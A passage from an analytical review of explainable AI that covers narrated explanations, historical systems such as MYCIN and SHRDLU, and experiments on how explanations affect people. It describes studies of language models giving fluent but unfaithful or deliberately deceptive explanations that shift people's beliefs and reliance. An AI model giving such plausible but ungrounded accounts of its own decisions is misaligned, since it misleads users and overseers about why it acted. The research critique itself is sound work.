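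Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, require an explanation to be sufficiently accurate and truthful, as well as to communicate well and satisfy the user. They show why satisfying the user is not enough with the example of thunder, which people have explained as Zeus throwing his thunderbolt. In the right setting, this account satisfies the listener and even suggests making a sacrifice in response to the noise. Besold and Uckelman leave open how much truth is sufficient.

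*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, a current proposal, is harder to classify. Its narrative explanations prioritize plausibility in context while "remaining bound by fidelity", but they may originate outside the model's internal processes. In its lending example, an auditor gets a report of which inputs mattered and the applicant gets a narrative. If nobody checks the narrative against the report, the auditor may be the only one who learns anything about the decision.

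The remaining reading is that the machine must derive its narration from what it did. This excludes the story about her job, because no step of the calculation involved employment. One way to test this is to change the calculation and see whether the narration changes too. If the bank deleted the postcode term from the formula, a derived narration would stop mentioning postcodes, while a program that imitates old letters would still mention them.

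A derived account can still be useless to the person who gets it, as the second row of this table shows.

| Account of the refusal | A narration? | Does she understand it? | Derived from the calculation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You changed jobs several times, so the system refused you." | yes | yes | no |
| "Affordability cleared, but a derog and a geo flag took you under cutoff." | yes | no | yes |
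| "Your income earned 8 points, but a missed payment cost 3 and your postcode 4, so you fell short of 5." | yes | yes | yes |

The proposal is worth defending only if the machine's account has to be both understood by users and derived from the system's calculation. The story about the missed payment comes straight from the calculation, so Salmon's condition is also needed to exclude it.

Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, goes further and makes the account itself the model. He calls a model explainable if a person can follow instructions in ordinary language and get the same result as the computer. One language model writes the instructions, such as to predict that any Titanic passenger travelling with four or more siblings or spouses died, and revises them based on its mistakes. A second, cheaper model applies them to each case. On five of six datasets, this method was more accurate than the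 standard explainable methods he compared it with.

The instructions given to the second model serve as the explanation, so nobody has to derive one, but the model still has to follow them. Baker had to abandon one model because it didn't follow instructions correctly, and he did not analyse the reasoning that the others wrote down. A reader also has to take into account that the final answer is a majority vote among three separate sets of instructions.

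### A fluent narrator may invent

The language model that wrote the stories about the 22-year-old borrower had been given the correct SHAP values. A narrator with less information, or with a reason to mislead, could produce much worse explanations. An article in Communications of the ACM warns that whoever generates explanations separately from the decision could choose them for their plausibility, and that the temptation will be strongest where someone may be legally liable, as when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian. Readers may not notice that an explanation was chosen this way. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which general users found XAIStories narratives more convincing than SHAP explanations alone in 93% of cases.

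The reply is to restrict what the narrator may use. Langley and his co-authors want the agent to store the states, actions and values it considered, and its reasons for preferring some options to others, and to draw its later answers from that memory. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whom the ACM article quotes, wants a detailed audit trail like the one an aircraft's flight recorder keeps. If every sentence of an account has to match an entry in such a record, someone can check the account, and they would find no entry for the sentence about unstable employment.

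This works for the loan formula and for a robot that searches through explicit plans. It works much less well for a large neural network, because nobody could read its complete record. Sovrano and his co-authors accept this restriction in their 2019 model, which takes only explainable data and processes as input, and they exclude deep neural networks by name. This makes the proposal safer, but it no longer covers the systems that people most want explained.

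### Some processes have no order to tell

A story tells events in order, but many calculations have no single order. The lender's formula gives 1 whether the system subtracts the postcode or the missed payment first. Cedro and Martens' model narrative contains the sentence "It starts by looking at the requested credit amount", and then brings in the applicant's age as a counterweight. In a random forest, each tree goes through its own series of questions and then the trees vote, so the forest as a whole doesn't start with the credit amount. The narrative's order comes from ranking the SHAP values by size. Cedro and Martens' continuity metric gives higher scores to texts whose sentence order matters more, so anyone writing explanations to score well on it would have an incentive to invent a sequence.

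Riedl's claim that any process can be told as a narrative still holds if the narrator treats the whole addition as one event. The system read the application, added up the points and compared the total with 5. These steps had to happen in that order, because the system could not compare the total before calculating it.

The harder case is a decision made up of many tiny contributions. Suppose another lender gives an applicant 12 points and then subtracts 0.01 for each of 1,000 card purchases. The applicant scores 2, and the pass mark is 5. No single purchase changed the outcome, but removing any 300 would have got the applicant approved. A narrator who blamed one purchase, or even ten, would be giving a false explanation. A short, true one would be "You made 1,000 purchases that each counted slightly against you, and with 300 fewer you would have passed."

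This story is possible only because the contributions have something in common that a person can name. Nobody could summarise 1,000 unrelated features, each with its own small weight, so neatly. Besold and Uckelman report the researcher Jenna Burrell's view that one source of opacity is the mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and human-scale reasoning. They think explanations can deal with this mismatch. That seems right when the contributions fall into groups that people recognise. Otherwise, the honest explanation may have to be that many small contributions added up and no short list of them made the difference.

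### A machine can be explained without narrating

A bank employee can explain a loan refusal by reading the lender's formula, even though the formula can't narrate what it does. So a machine doesn't need to be able to narrate its task to be explainable.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, define the system that explains separately from the system it explains. In their example, a man tries several times to order a coffee from a smart coffee machine, gives up, and later gets a notification about it from his smart home app. The app is the explainer, and the coffee machine is the system it explains. They call a system "self-explainable" when the ability to explain is part of that system.

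A small change to the proposal can answer this objection. It can require that someone or something be able to derive an understandable narration from what the machine did, rather than that the machine narrate. The record the machine leaves then matters most, and a clerk, an app or an independent auditor could use it to produce the narration. A separate narrator may even be preferable where the machine's owner has something to hide, provided that the owner must hand over the full record.

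### People narrate too, and often wrongly

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Only 12% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far left, while 40% chose the one on the far right. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

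Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices. When asked why they did something, people report a cause that would normally be plausible. Outsiders who hear a description of the situation tend to give the same reasons as the people who were in it. They argued that a correct report is often correct because the plausible cause happened to be the real one. The bank's letter-writing program can produce correct explanations in the same way.

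One response, roughly Zerilli's position on standards, is that machines need not do better than people. But Besold and Uckelman note that many people are good at rationalising their decisions afterwards, and that we generally don't count these rationalisations as adequate explanations. For example, anyone who learned about the stockings experiment would stop believing a shopper who said they chose a pair for its weave.

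The finding counts heavily against treating fluent narration as a sign that the narrator knows how the decision was made. That applies to chatbots too, and some language models misdescribe even their own arithmetic. The finding counts much less against accounts based on records. Langley and his co-authors compare their agent's memory to the "think-aloud protocols" that the researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon collected from people as they solved problems. The shoppers had no record of how they chose and had to reconstruct it. A lending system can store each addition as it makes it, so whoever writes the refusal letter can look up what happened.

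## Systems built to narrate what they did

Since about 1970, programmers have built machines that record their own steps and answer questions from that record. Each system shows what is possible under its own conditions, the most important of which is where the words in its answers come from.

### Answers from the program's own goals and rules

Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language*, describes SHRDLU, a program that moved toy blocks in response to typed English commands. *SHRDLU the Robot* reproduces a session in which a user tells the program to stack two red blocks and a green one. To do this, it first has to move a green pyramid out of the way. When the user later asks why it picked up the pyramid, it prints "To get rid of it." The user asks why it did that, and it prints "To clear off the red cube." Its answers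 to two more questions lead back to the stack the user ordered.

The notes *WINOGRAD'S SHRDLU* trace the program's answers to "why" questions to a tree of subgoals. The program broke each command into goals and each goal into smaller ones, and it answers each "why" with the goal one step up the tree. The answer "To clear off the red cube" is faithful because the program moved the pyramid in order to clear the cube.

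MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, did something similar with if-then rules. It asked a doctor about a patient, worked out which organisms were probably causing an infection, and recommended drugs. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group realised that an English version would partly explain to doctors why the program was asking its questions.

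*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the finished version. The rules used about 60 basic functions, each with an English template. The program printed a rule in English by filling in the blanks, so the sentence the doctor read and the instruction the computer followed came from the same rule. The program also built a "history tree", which recorded each goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed.

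In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program responds that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three facts it has already established, and gives the rule it is trying to use. The rule is that if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, the program shows the next goal, identifying the organism.

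The doctor can also go down the tree by entering HOW 1.3 to ask about one of the three facts, that the organism can live with or without oxygen. The program names rule 27 as the source of that fact. For the result of the Gram stain, a laboratory test, the program answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

MYCIN's routines for answering questions relied on their programmers' understanding of the code that selected and ran the rules, and did not read the code itself. The explanations could therefore still be false in one case, if someone changed the code without updating the routines. MYCIN would then have fluently described how the old code worked.

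### Why rule traces disappointed people

A survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for a program like MYCIN. MYCIN's explanations were often inadequate, and in 1979 and 1980 the MYCIN group studied examples to find out why. Some answers were inadequate because the question had been misunderstood. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that a simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come up earlier.

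Other answers were correct but too narrow. Wallis and Shortliffe wrote in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (1982) that MYCIN accurately described a portion of its reasoning, usually one rule at a time. Anyone who wanted to understand the whole line of reasoning had to ask for every rule. Users could get a summary of several rules by adding a number to WHY, but they seldom did.

The more serious problem was that the rules left out the medical reasons behind them. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes Clancey's attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule reads "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug settles in developing bones and can blacken permanent teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason, so a student who asks why sees only the rule itself.

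Yet the rule faithfully explains what MYCIN did. The program ruled out the drug because of the patient's age, and it had no information about bones or teeth. Mentioning bones and teeth would have justified the rule and taught the student something, but it would not have described a step in the computation. Clancey found that even physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

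The order of the questions was also hard to explain. A student who asked why the program considered one disease before another would expect a medical reason, but often there was none. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers depended on when someone had entered each rule. The answer "that rule has a lower number" would be true but would teach the student nothing about diagnosis. Within a rule, the author had sometimes ordered the conditions for a good reason, for example to check for meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, but MYCIN had no record of that reason.

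Wallis and Shortliffe tried to fit explanations to the user. Their prototype gave each concept in a chain of causes a complexity score, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. If a user with a rating of 3 asks how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones, the program mentions one step in between, too much calcium in the blood. If the user asks for more detail, it adds the breakdown of bone and the extra calcium in the urine. The program skips steps the user is unlikely to need, but the underlying chain stays the same.

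### Genesis, which stores its own work as a story

MYCIN needed a separate routine for each type of question. Genesis, a program by Patrick Winston and his group at MIT, uses a more general method, because it stores a record of its own problem solving in the same form as the stories it reads.

*The Genesis Enterprise* (Winston and Holmes, 2018) describes Genesis, a system that reads stories of up to 100 sentences in simple English, such as a summary of *Macbeth*. It turns each story into an "inner story", a set of descriptions of events, actions and relations in a formal internal language, connected by links such as cause, enablement and time. An inner story needs no beginning, middle or end. The links matter more, because a program needs a record of causes, not just a list of events, to answer a "why" question.

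In *Self-Aware Problem Solving*, Winston (2018) describes a program, Genesis, that keeps an account of its own reasoning. While it works on a question about a murder, "Did Lu kill Shan because America is individualistic?", Genesis also records its steps as a story in its inner language. From this record it can describe in English what it is doing, summarise its work, find concepts in its own reasoning, and look for similar problems it has solved before.

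Using the same tools for both kinds of story is risky. When Genesis reads that Macbeth angered Macduff and that Macduff killed him, it can infer that the first event caused the second, although that link isn't in the text. Winston and Holmes built this in because people read that way, and it is a sensible way to read a play. But if Genesis filled gaps in the story of its own work like this, it would be guessing at its reasons, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings. The record has to contain the real links already, so that the program doesn't need to guess them.

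Winston suggests that these ideas will lead to more trustworthy systems, but Genesis doesn't provide statistical evidence for that. He and Holmes compare Genesis to the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane and put off statistical comparisons until other systems have a similar range of abilities.

### One robot route for two readers

A robot's journey is easier to narrate than a diagnosis because the robot's steps already come in order. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) presents an algorithm that turns an office robot's route into English. The robot carries objects and accompanies visitors through three connected buildings. The reader, or someone acting for them, chooses a setting on each of three dimensions of the description.

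| Dimension | What it controls | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | the vocabulary | coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns; rooms, corridors and other landmarks |
| Locality | the part of the route | all of it; one building or floor; the area around one landmark |
| Specificity | the amount of detail | a general picture; a summary for each floor; every stretch of the route |

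The algorithm then takes six steps:

1. It selects the vocabulary for the chosen level of abstraction.
2. It labels the points on the route, using a map on which people have marked rooms, corridors and other landmarks.
3. It cuts the route down to the part the reader wants.
4. It divides that part into segments, one for each statement.
5. It fills in a sentence template for each segment.
6. It joins the sentences together with "then".

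In the paper's example, the robot goes from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. A researcher in the lab wants the whole route in full detail, with landmarks. The algorithm labels the points and merges neighbouring points with the same label, which leaves seven segments: the first office, a corridor, the lift, a bridge, a kitchen, another corridor and the second office. The account begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and goes on to describe the other five segments.

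A person who walked with the robot wants to know only how far they went on the seventh floor, so the algorithm uses distances and times instead of landmarks. It leaves out the third floor, treats the rest of the route as a single segment, and produces "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." The two accounts share almost no details, but both describe the same route and neither contradicts the other.

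Rosenthal and colleagues ran the algorithm on 24 routes at every combination of settings and counted the words and numbers in the output. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and narratives giving only the general picture averaged 10 to 18. This shows that the settings work as intended, but no readers took part, so the test doesn't show whether the narratives helped anyone understand the robot better.

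The algorithm translates a route plan and does not yet distinguish between a route the robot will take and one it has taken, though the paper describes the resulting accounts as narrations of the robot's experience. If a locked door forced the robot to turn back, a narration based on the original plan would describe a route the robot did not complete. To avoid this, the algorithm would need a log of where the robot went.

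The accounts also don't give causes. One of the paper's reasons for building the system is that an office worker may want to know why the robot was late. Neither example could be used to find that out, although an account that included times might show where the delay occurred.

### Language models as narrators

A robot that reports through templates can describe only situations that a programmer foresaw. In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) used a language model instead. Their system, RONAR, narrates the work of a one-armed household robot as it puts a cup in the sink, microwaves food, hangs up a hat or collects dirty clothes.

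RONAR combines camera images, readings from the robot's joints and other parts, and the planner's record of goals and outcomes. It first picks out moments at which a lot has changed. A language model summarises each kind of data in words, and then it writes the next piece of narration:

nₜ = LLM(Nₜ₋₁, sₜ | m)

Here sₜ is the new summary, Nₜ₋₁ is everything the system has narrated so far, and m is the mode. The earlier narration is included so that the model doesn't repeat itself. There are three modes:

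- Alert mode reports only what needs the user's attention.
- Info mode gives a short account in several sentences, without numbers or the names of parts.
- Debug mode includes all the details, with numbers and names.

To test the system, Wang and colleagues recorded 70 runs containing 76 failures, and experts labelled when each failure happened, why it happened, and how to recover from it. RONAR was 50% better at locating failures and 19% better at explaining them than a version that had only the camera images. This is good evidence for the value of a trace, because the robot's internal readings and its planner's record contained information about the failures that the camera images did not.

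The researchers also asked 24 people to say when and why the robot had failed in four recorded cases. They used plain video, video with sensor data, selected frames, or selected frames with RONAR's narration. People did best with the narration, because they were about as accurate as with plain video but needed much less time. Adding the raw sensor data to the video didn't make them more accurate, even though it gave them more of the trace.

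The paper describes this as more efficient recovery from failures, but participants only had to find and explain the failures, not fix them. A separate test scored RONAR's own recommendations for recovery. The results support using narration for diagnosis, but they don't establish that it would help a person repair the robot faster.

RONAR can miss failures when it selects moments to describe, and it can add unsupported details when it writes about them. With all three kinds of data and a fairly sensitive setting, the system kept an average of about 251 of 1,018 frames per run, and these captured 74% of the failures. The language model may still work out from later events that something went wrong, but it can't describe a moment it never received. Unlike MYCIN's templates, which could only state facts found in the rules and the history tree, a language model can add any detail that sounds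 likely, so someone has to compare its sentences with the data.

### Robots that forget

A robot that works in a home for months can't keep everything it records, so the record it answers from will have gaps. *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory built for the humanoid robot ARMAR-7 that discards most details but is meant to keep those its users care about. The robot has to answer questions such as "Where did you put my keys?"

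The memory is a tree, with single observations at the bottom and summaries of events, goals and longer periods above them. A language model updates the summaries as new observations arrive. Every entry has an expiry time. By default, an observation might last 15 minutes and a goal summary might last a day. When an entry expires, a language model rates its relevance, and the system extends its life by the default period multiplied by that rating. For example, an observation from 10:00 would expire at 10:15, but a rating of 4 would keep it until 11:15.

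Users can teach the robot what to keep. If someone asks about a detail the robot no longer has and tells it to remember such things, a language model adds a rule in ordinary language, which is then used in later ratings.

Bärmann and colleagues report that their system reduced memory size by 45% and the computing needed to answer questions by 35%. In simulated household tasks, forgetting hurt performance most in the first round of questions, when versions that forgot did about half as well as a version that kept everything. The test was deliberately hard, with questions asked after the relevant details would normally have expired. After feedback, the system's accuracy rose by 70% in the second round, and on shorter histories it roughly matched the version that kept everything.

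The system leaves a placeholder where it has deleted something, so the robot can report that it has forgotten, which is an advantage over a narrator that fills every gap. But if the robot mistakes one object for another, the mistake may pass into the higher-level summaries and remain there after the original observation expires, when nobody can check it. A long-term memory of this kind therefore needs to keep the evidence for anything people may later dispute.

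### Rationalisation: borrowing people's reasons

Some systems produce similar-sounding accounts without using a trace. In 2018, Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and their colleagues introduced one such approach, which they call rationalisation. They recorded people explaining their moves aloud while playing Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They then trained a neural network to translate a game situation and a move into the kind of reason a player had given. The network supplies reasons for the moves of a separate program that plays the game.

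A person playing the game might say that they jumped forward because there was a gap between the cars. The rationalising network can learn to produce this sentence whenever the frog jumps into a gap. But the program playing the game may have learned its moves from rewards, without anything that corresponds to the person's reason. If another program made the same moves for different reasons, the network would produce exactly the same explanations, because its only inputs are the situation and the move.

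Ehsan and his colleagues openly present rationalisation as a way to explain behaviour as if a human had done it, for users who want a quick and natural account.

### Explingo and its grader

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) starts from something closer to the model, the SHAP values for a prediction, and has a language model turn them into prose. In one example, a house's 2,090 square feet of living space adds $16,382 to its predicted price, and the language model writes that the space adds about $16,400. A second component, the grader, checks the text on four points.

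| Grade | What it checks | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | whether the values and directions in the text match the SHAP explanation | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Completeness | whether the text covers every input supplied, with its value and direction | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| Fluency | how closely the style matches a few examples written by people | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Conciseness | how many words the text uses for each input | 0 to 4 | 1 |

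A formula calculates conciseness, and a language model assigns the other three grades. With these weights, each grade counts for up to 4 of the 16 points. A text that leaves out an input can still be accurate, but it loses points for completeness.

The grader agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 test cases for accuracy. That figure is probably a little high, since Zytek and colleagues adjusted the grader's instructions on the same 50 cases until it agreed at least 95% of the time. The grader made some clear mistakes on other texts. In one case, the SHAP values showed that a mushroom's lack of smell and broad gills pushed the prediction toward poisonous. The text reported this correctly, but the grader marked it as inaccurate. The researchers speculate that the language model's safety training had made it cautious about mushrooms.

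Copying a style also lowered the narrator's accuracy score. Without examples to imitate, the narrator got the full 4 points for accuracy but less than 1 for conciseness. With five handwritten examples, conciseness rose to about 3.7 and accuracy fell to 3.1. Part of that fall came from the grader, which seems to have rejected phrases such as "the larger file size" because it had no information about what size was normal.

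Even a perfect grader would miss the most important comparison, because none of the four grades compares the text or the SHAP values with the model. The accuracy grade compares the text only with the SHAP values. In the earlier example with three inputs, SHAP gave the largest value to an input that made no difference to the decision. A text reporting that this input did the most to raise the score would deserve full marks for accuracy, but a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the decision depended on it.

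Zytek and colleagues also want future versions to rationalise. In their example, a house has a higher predicted price because it dates from 1930, and the narrator could add that older houses in this market have better materials and a unique history. The researchers see this as a way to discover new knowledge, and it might be a useful idea about the housing market. But the SHAP values show only that the year raised the prediction. The rest would come from what the language model has read about old houses, and readers need to know which part is a guess.

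### Steps that people had already named

SHRDLU, MYCIN and the office robot show that an account can be readable and also come from the process it describes. In each case, people had given the steps a meaning before the machine took them. Winograd's SHRDLU worked with goals such as clearing off a cube, MYCIN's functions came with English templates, and someone had marked the kitchen on the robot's map.

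A large neural network has no such labels, so the success of these systems is no evidence that anyone could narrate a network's computation in the same way.

RONAR's robot uses both kinds of process, with a planner that has named goals directing its work and a neural network finding objects for some tasks. If the network misses a cup on the table, the log contains enough information to report "I looked for the cup and did not find it." The log doesn't record why the network missed the cup, so any explanation the narrator gave, such as poor light, would be a guess.

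## Experiments with people: what explanations do to their readers

Only 24 people tested RONAR's narrations of a household robot's work. Experiments on explanations of predictions often involve several hundred people, but they don't all measure the same thing.

Suppose a bank officer reviews the lending system's recommendations and reads an explanation with each one. She may find the explanation convincing, and she may understand it, meaning she can correctly say what it implies. She may rely on the system more, accepting its recommendations more often whether they are right or wrong. She may also make more correct decisions. The false story about an unstable job could convince her and increase her reliance without improving her decisions.

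### Stories are easier to understand than charts

Few people without training can read a chart of SHAP values. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, used the language model GPT-4 to turn these values into short stories called XAIstories, which later studies compared with other methods. In one survey, 66 people with no data science background read stories about predictions, such as whether a student would fail mathematics. They called the story a convincing interpretation in 93.2% of cases. These readers saw only the stories, so the figure measures plausibility, although *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes it as a comparison with SHAP values alone.

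Another survey tested understanding by having 68 people play bank employees and answer questions about a credit model's decisions. They used a story for some applicants and a SHAP chart for others.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best describes the reason for this assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How is a change in two of the inputs likely to affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
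| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The largest is on the question that required a summary, but the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to end each story with one, while readers of the chart had to work out their own. The second question is a better test, and the advantage there was 16 percentage points.

A fourth question was what credit decision the reader would make. Readers agreed with the model 44.1% of the time with either format, so the stories improved their understanding without increasing their agreement with the model.

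The same researchers also tested stories about image recognition errors. In one case, a program labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label. When told about the cloud, GPT-4 wrote that it might resemble the trail of a missile launch. Without that information, GPT-4 attributed the error to the lighthouse's long shape. Across six images, people found the stories based on the blurring test at least as convincing as their own explanations 75.4% of the time. The figure was still 66.8% for stories written without the test results, so GPT-4 could usually convince people without evidence about the program's behaviour.

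### More reliance without better decisions

Laura Marusich and three colleagues measured reliance and accuracy together in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They recruited 320 people online and assigned 40 to each of eight conditions. Half judged whether people in US census data earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether secondary school students would pass a course. One student, for example, was 17, studied for five to ten hours a week, had never failed a class and had been absent twice.

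Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In each half, one group saw only the prediction, and the other three also read an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The prompts asked GPT-4o for its verdict before its reasons, so the written reasons can't have helped it reach the verdict.

Each participant made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether it was right. GPT-4o was right in roughly 67% to 69% of the student cases and 72% to 76% of the census cases.

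Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. But the type of explanation had no reliable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44). It accounted for about 0.9% of the variation in accuracy that remained after setting aside the effects of the dataset (partial eta squared = 0.009).

The explanations did affect reliance (p = 0.03), but this effect was also small, explaining about 3% of the variation. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The increase for the somewhat persuasive style fell just short of significance. Reliance declined with the extreme style, perhaps because people found its exaggerated language unconvincing.

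To find out why extra reliance hadn't improved accuracy, the researchers analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. They hadn't planned this analysis, so its results are more tentative. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, especially when they saw no explanation. The explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. With only two possible answers, a participant's accuracy is

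accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

where p is the share of predictions that are right, r is the share of right predictions the participant follows, and w is the share of wrong ones. If p is 0.7 and an explanation raises both r and w by 5 percentage points, accuracy rises by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points. With 80 people for each type of explanation, the experiment could easily have missed a gain that small. It is therefore better evidence against a large benefit than against any benefit at all.

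Some other exploratory results were less favourable to persuasive writing. The share of participants who were more accurate than GPT-4o was about 30% when they saw only the prediction, 31% with a neutral explanation, 22.5% with a somewhat persuasive one and 23.8% with an extremely persuasive one, although these differences could be due to chance. People also took much longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only once all the text had appeared.

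iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a press report, describes another experiment with a similar result. In that study, AI recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions. Adding a narrative made evaluators follow the advice more often and made them less likely to challenge wrong advice, but it did not improve their decisions.

Other experiments found different effects on reliance. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports experiments on choosing job candidates, in which heatmap explanations increased reliance only on correct advice, and only when participants had no time pressure. The explanations did not improve performance overall.

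Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes (2025) tested explanations with 441 non-experts in *Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key to appropriate user reliance*. The explanations improved both participants' reliance on the AI and the accuracy of their decisions. However, verbal explanations increased the risk of following bad advice, and combining them with numerical measures of certainty increased blind trust further.

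These results don't have to contradict each other. If a system is right 90% of the time, the same 5-point rise in reliance on right and wrong predictions improves accuracy by 4 points instead of 2. So explanations can improve decisions just by making people follow a good system more often, even if nobody learns anything from them.

### Convincing explanations of false claims

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured belief instead of reliance. The main analysis covers 589 participants and 11,780 ratings of news headlines. People rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an older language model. The feedback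 was sometimes deceptive, meaning it called a true headline false or a false one true.

A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison is harder to interpret, because someone who already believes a true headline can raise their rating only a little when an honest explanation agrees, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. The comparison with labels alone avoids this problem, because the label and the explanation push the reader in the same direction.

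Readers did have some protection when an explanation was illogical, meaning that the label would not follow from it even if it were true. One false headline said that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The explanation "Vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than any other source" would be false but logical, because it would support the headline if it were true. "Vaccine factories use a lot of energy" would be illogical, because even if true it would not be enough to support the headline. For false headlines, illogical explanations left belief 0.35 points lower than logical ones did, which is about as much as deceptive explanations had added on average. For true headlines, the researchers found no significant difference.

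Personal qualities offered less protection. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly harder to mislead. People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when they read a deceptive explanation. Labels more easily misled people who trusted AI more, but trust did not significantly change the additional effect of the explanations.

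Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise bad logic, although they did not test such training. It would help only against deceptions that use bad logic, because a logically valid argument can still have false premises. They also describe earlier research in which an AI system asked people questions instead of telling them the answer. The questions helped people spot flawed statements better than explanations from a system that was always correct.

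Explanations can both improve and distort people's judgement in the same experiment. *Plausibility Machines* describes a study in which people rated the bias of news articles before and after reading an explanation of that bias by an expert or a language model. Their ratings became more accurate overall, and the model's explanations had more influence than the experts'. But the model had been asked to identify bias and did so even in articles with little or none, and people who read its explanations of those articles saw more bias than there was.

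In these experiments, a "deceptive" explanation is one that is false about the world, whether or not it accurately describes the system's process. Neither experiment tested whether explanations were faithful to that process. An explanation could give a false reason for believing a headline and still faithfully report what led the model to its label.

### Why bogus explanations failed to increase reliance

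Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, came closer to testing faithfulness. They used "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but have no connection to how the system works. Eighty people guessed whether songs from past Eurovision Song Contests had finished first or last. They could read the lyrics and listen to a 20-second clip. Then they saw predictions from an AI system called "ABBA-cadabra" and could change their answers.

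The AI system didn't exist, and the researchers chose its predictions so that exactly half were right. For the 40 people who received explanations, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT write as if that line had influenced the prediction most.

The explanations did not increase reliance. In both groups, people switched to the AI's answer in an average of 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Ten people in the group without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven in the group with them. Yet median trust, measured by a questionnaire scored from −2 to 2, was higher with explanations (−0.22) than without (−0.55). Only 31 people completed the questionnaire, and none of the differences in switching was statistically significant, so a larger study is needed to test whether explanations raise trust without changing behaviour.

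Spillner and colleagues suggest that people were attached to their first answers. But in the experiment with census and student data, participants saw the prediction before making any decision. Attachment to a first answer may be part of the reason, but participants in the headline experiment also answered first, and explanations still changed their ratings. Moving a slider slightly may be easier than abandoning a yes-or-no answer.

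The participants also had good reasons to ignore ABBA-cadabra. Before they saw its predictions, one group got 63% of the songs right and the other got 70%, while ABBA-cadabra got 50%. They could hear the music, and the researchers had told them that the AI used only the artist, country and lyrics. Five of the 23 people who commented on the explanations found them plausible but thought the system had too little information. People reading an unfamiliar headline usually don't have this kind of advantage over a system presented as a fact-checker.

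In a later experiment, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) varied whether people saw the AI's suggestion immediately or only after making their own decision. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a gap between how much people say they trust the system and how much they rely on it. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

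### Reasons without content

A reason can persuade people even when it contains no information. In a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and her colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of other people at a photocopier. More people agreed to a small request when the person added "because I have to make copies", although everyone in the queue had to make copies. This reason did not help when the request was larger.

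Malin Eiband and her colleagues applied this idea to software in 2019, using "placebic" explanations, which are justifications that contain no information. Spillner and colleagues report that these could affect trust about as much as real explanations. More recently, Shymanski and colleagues, as cited by Lukassen and colleagues, found that users were as satisfied with placebic explanations as with ones they could act on.

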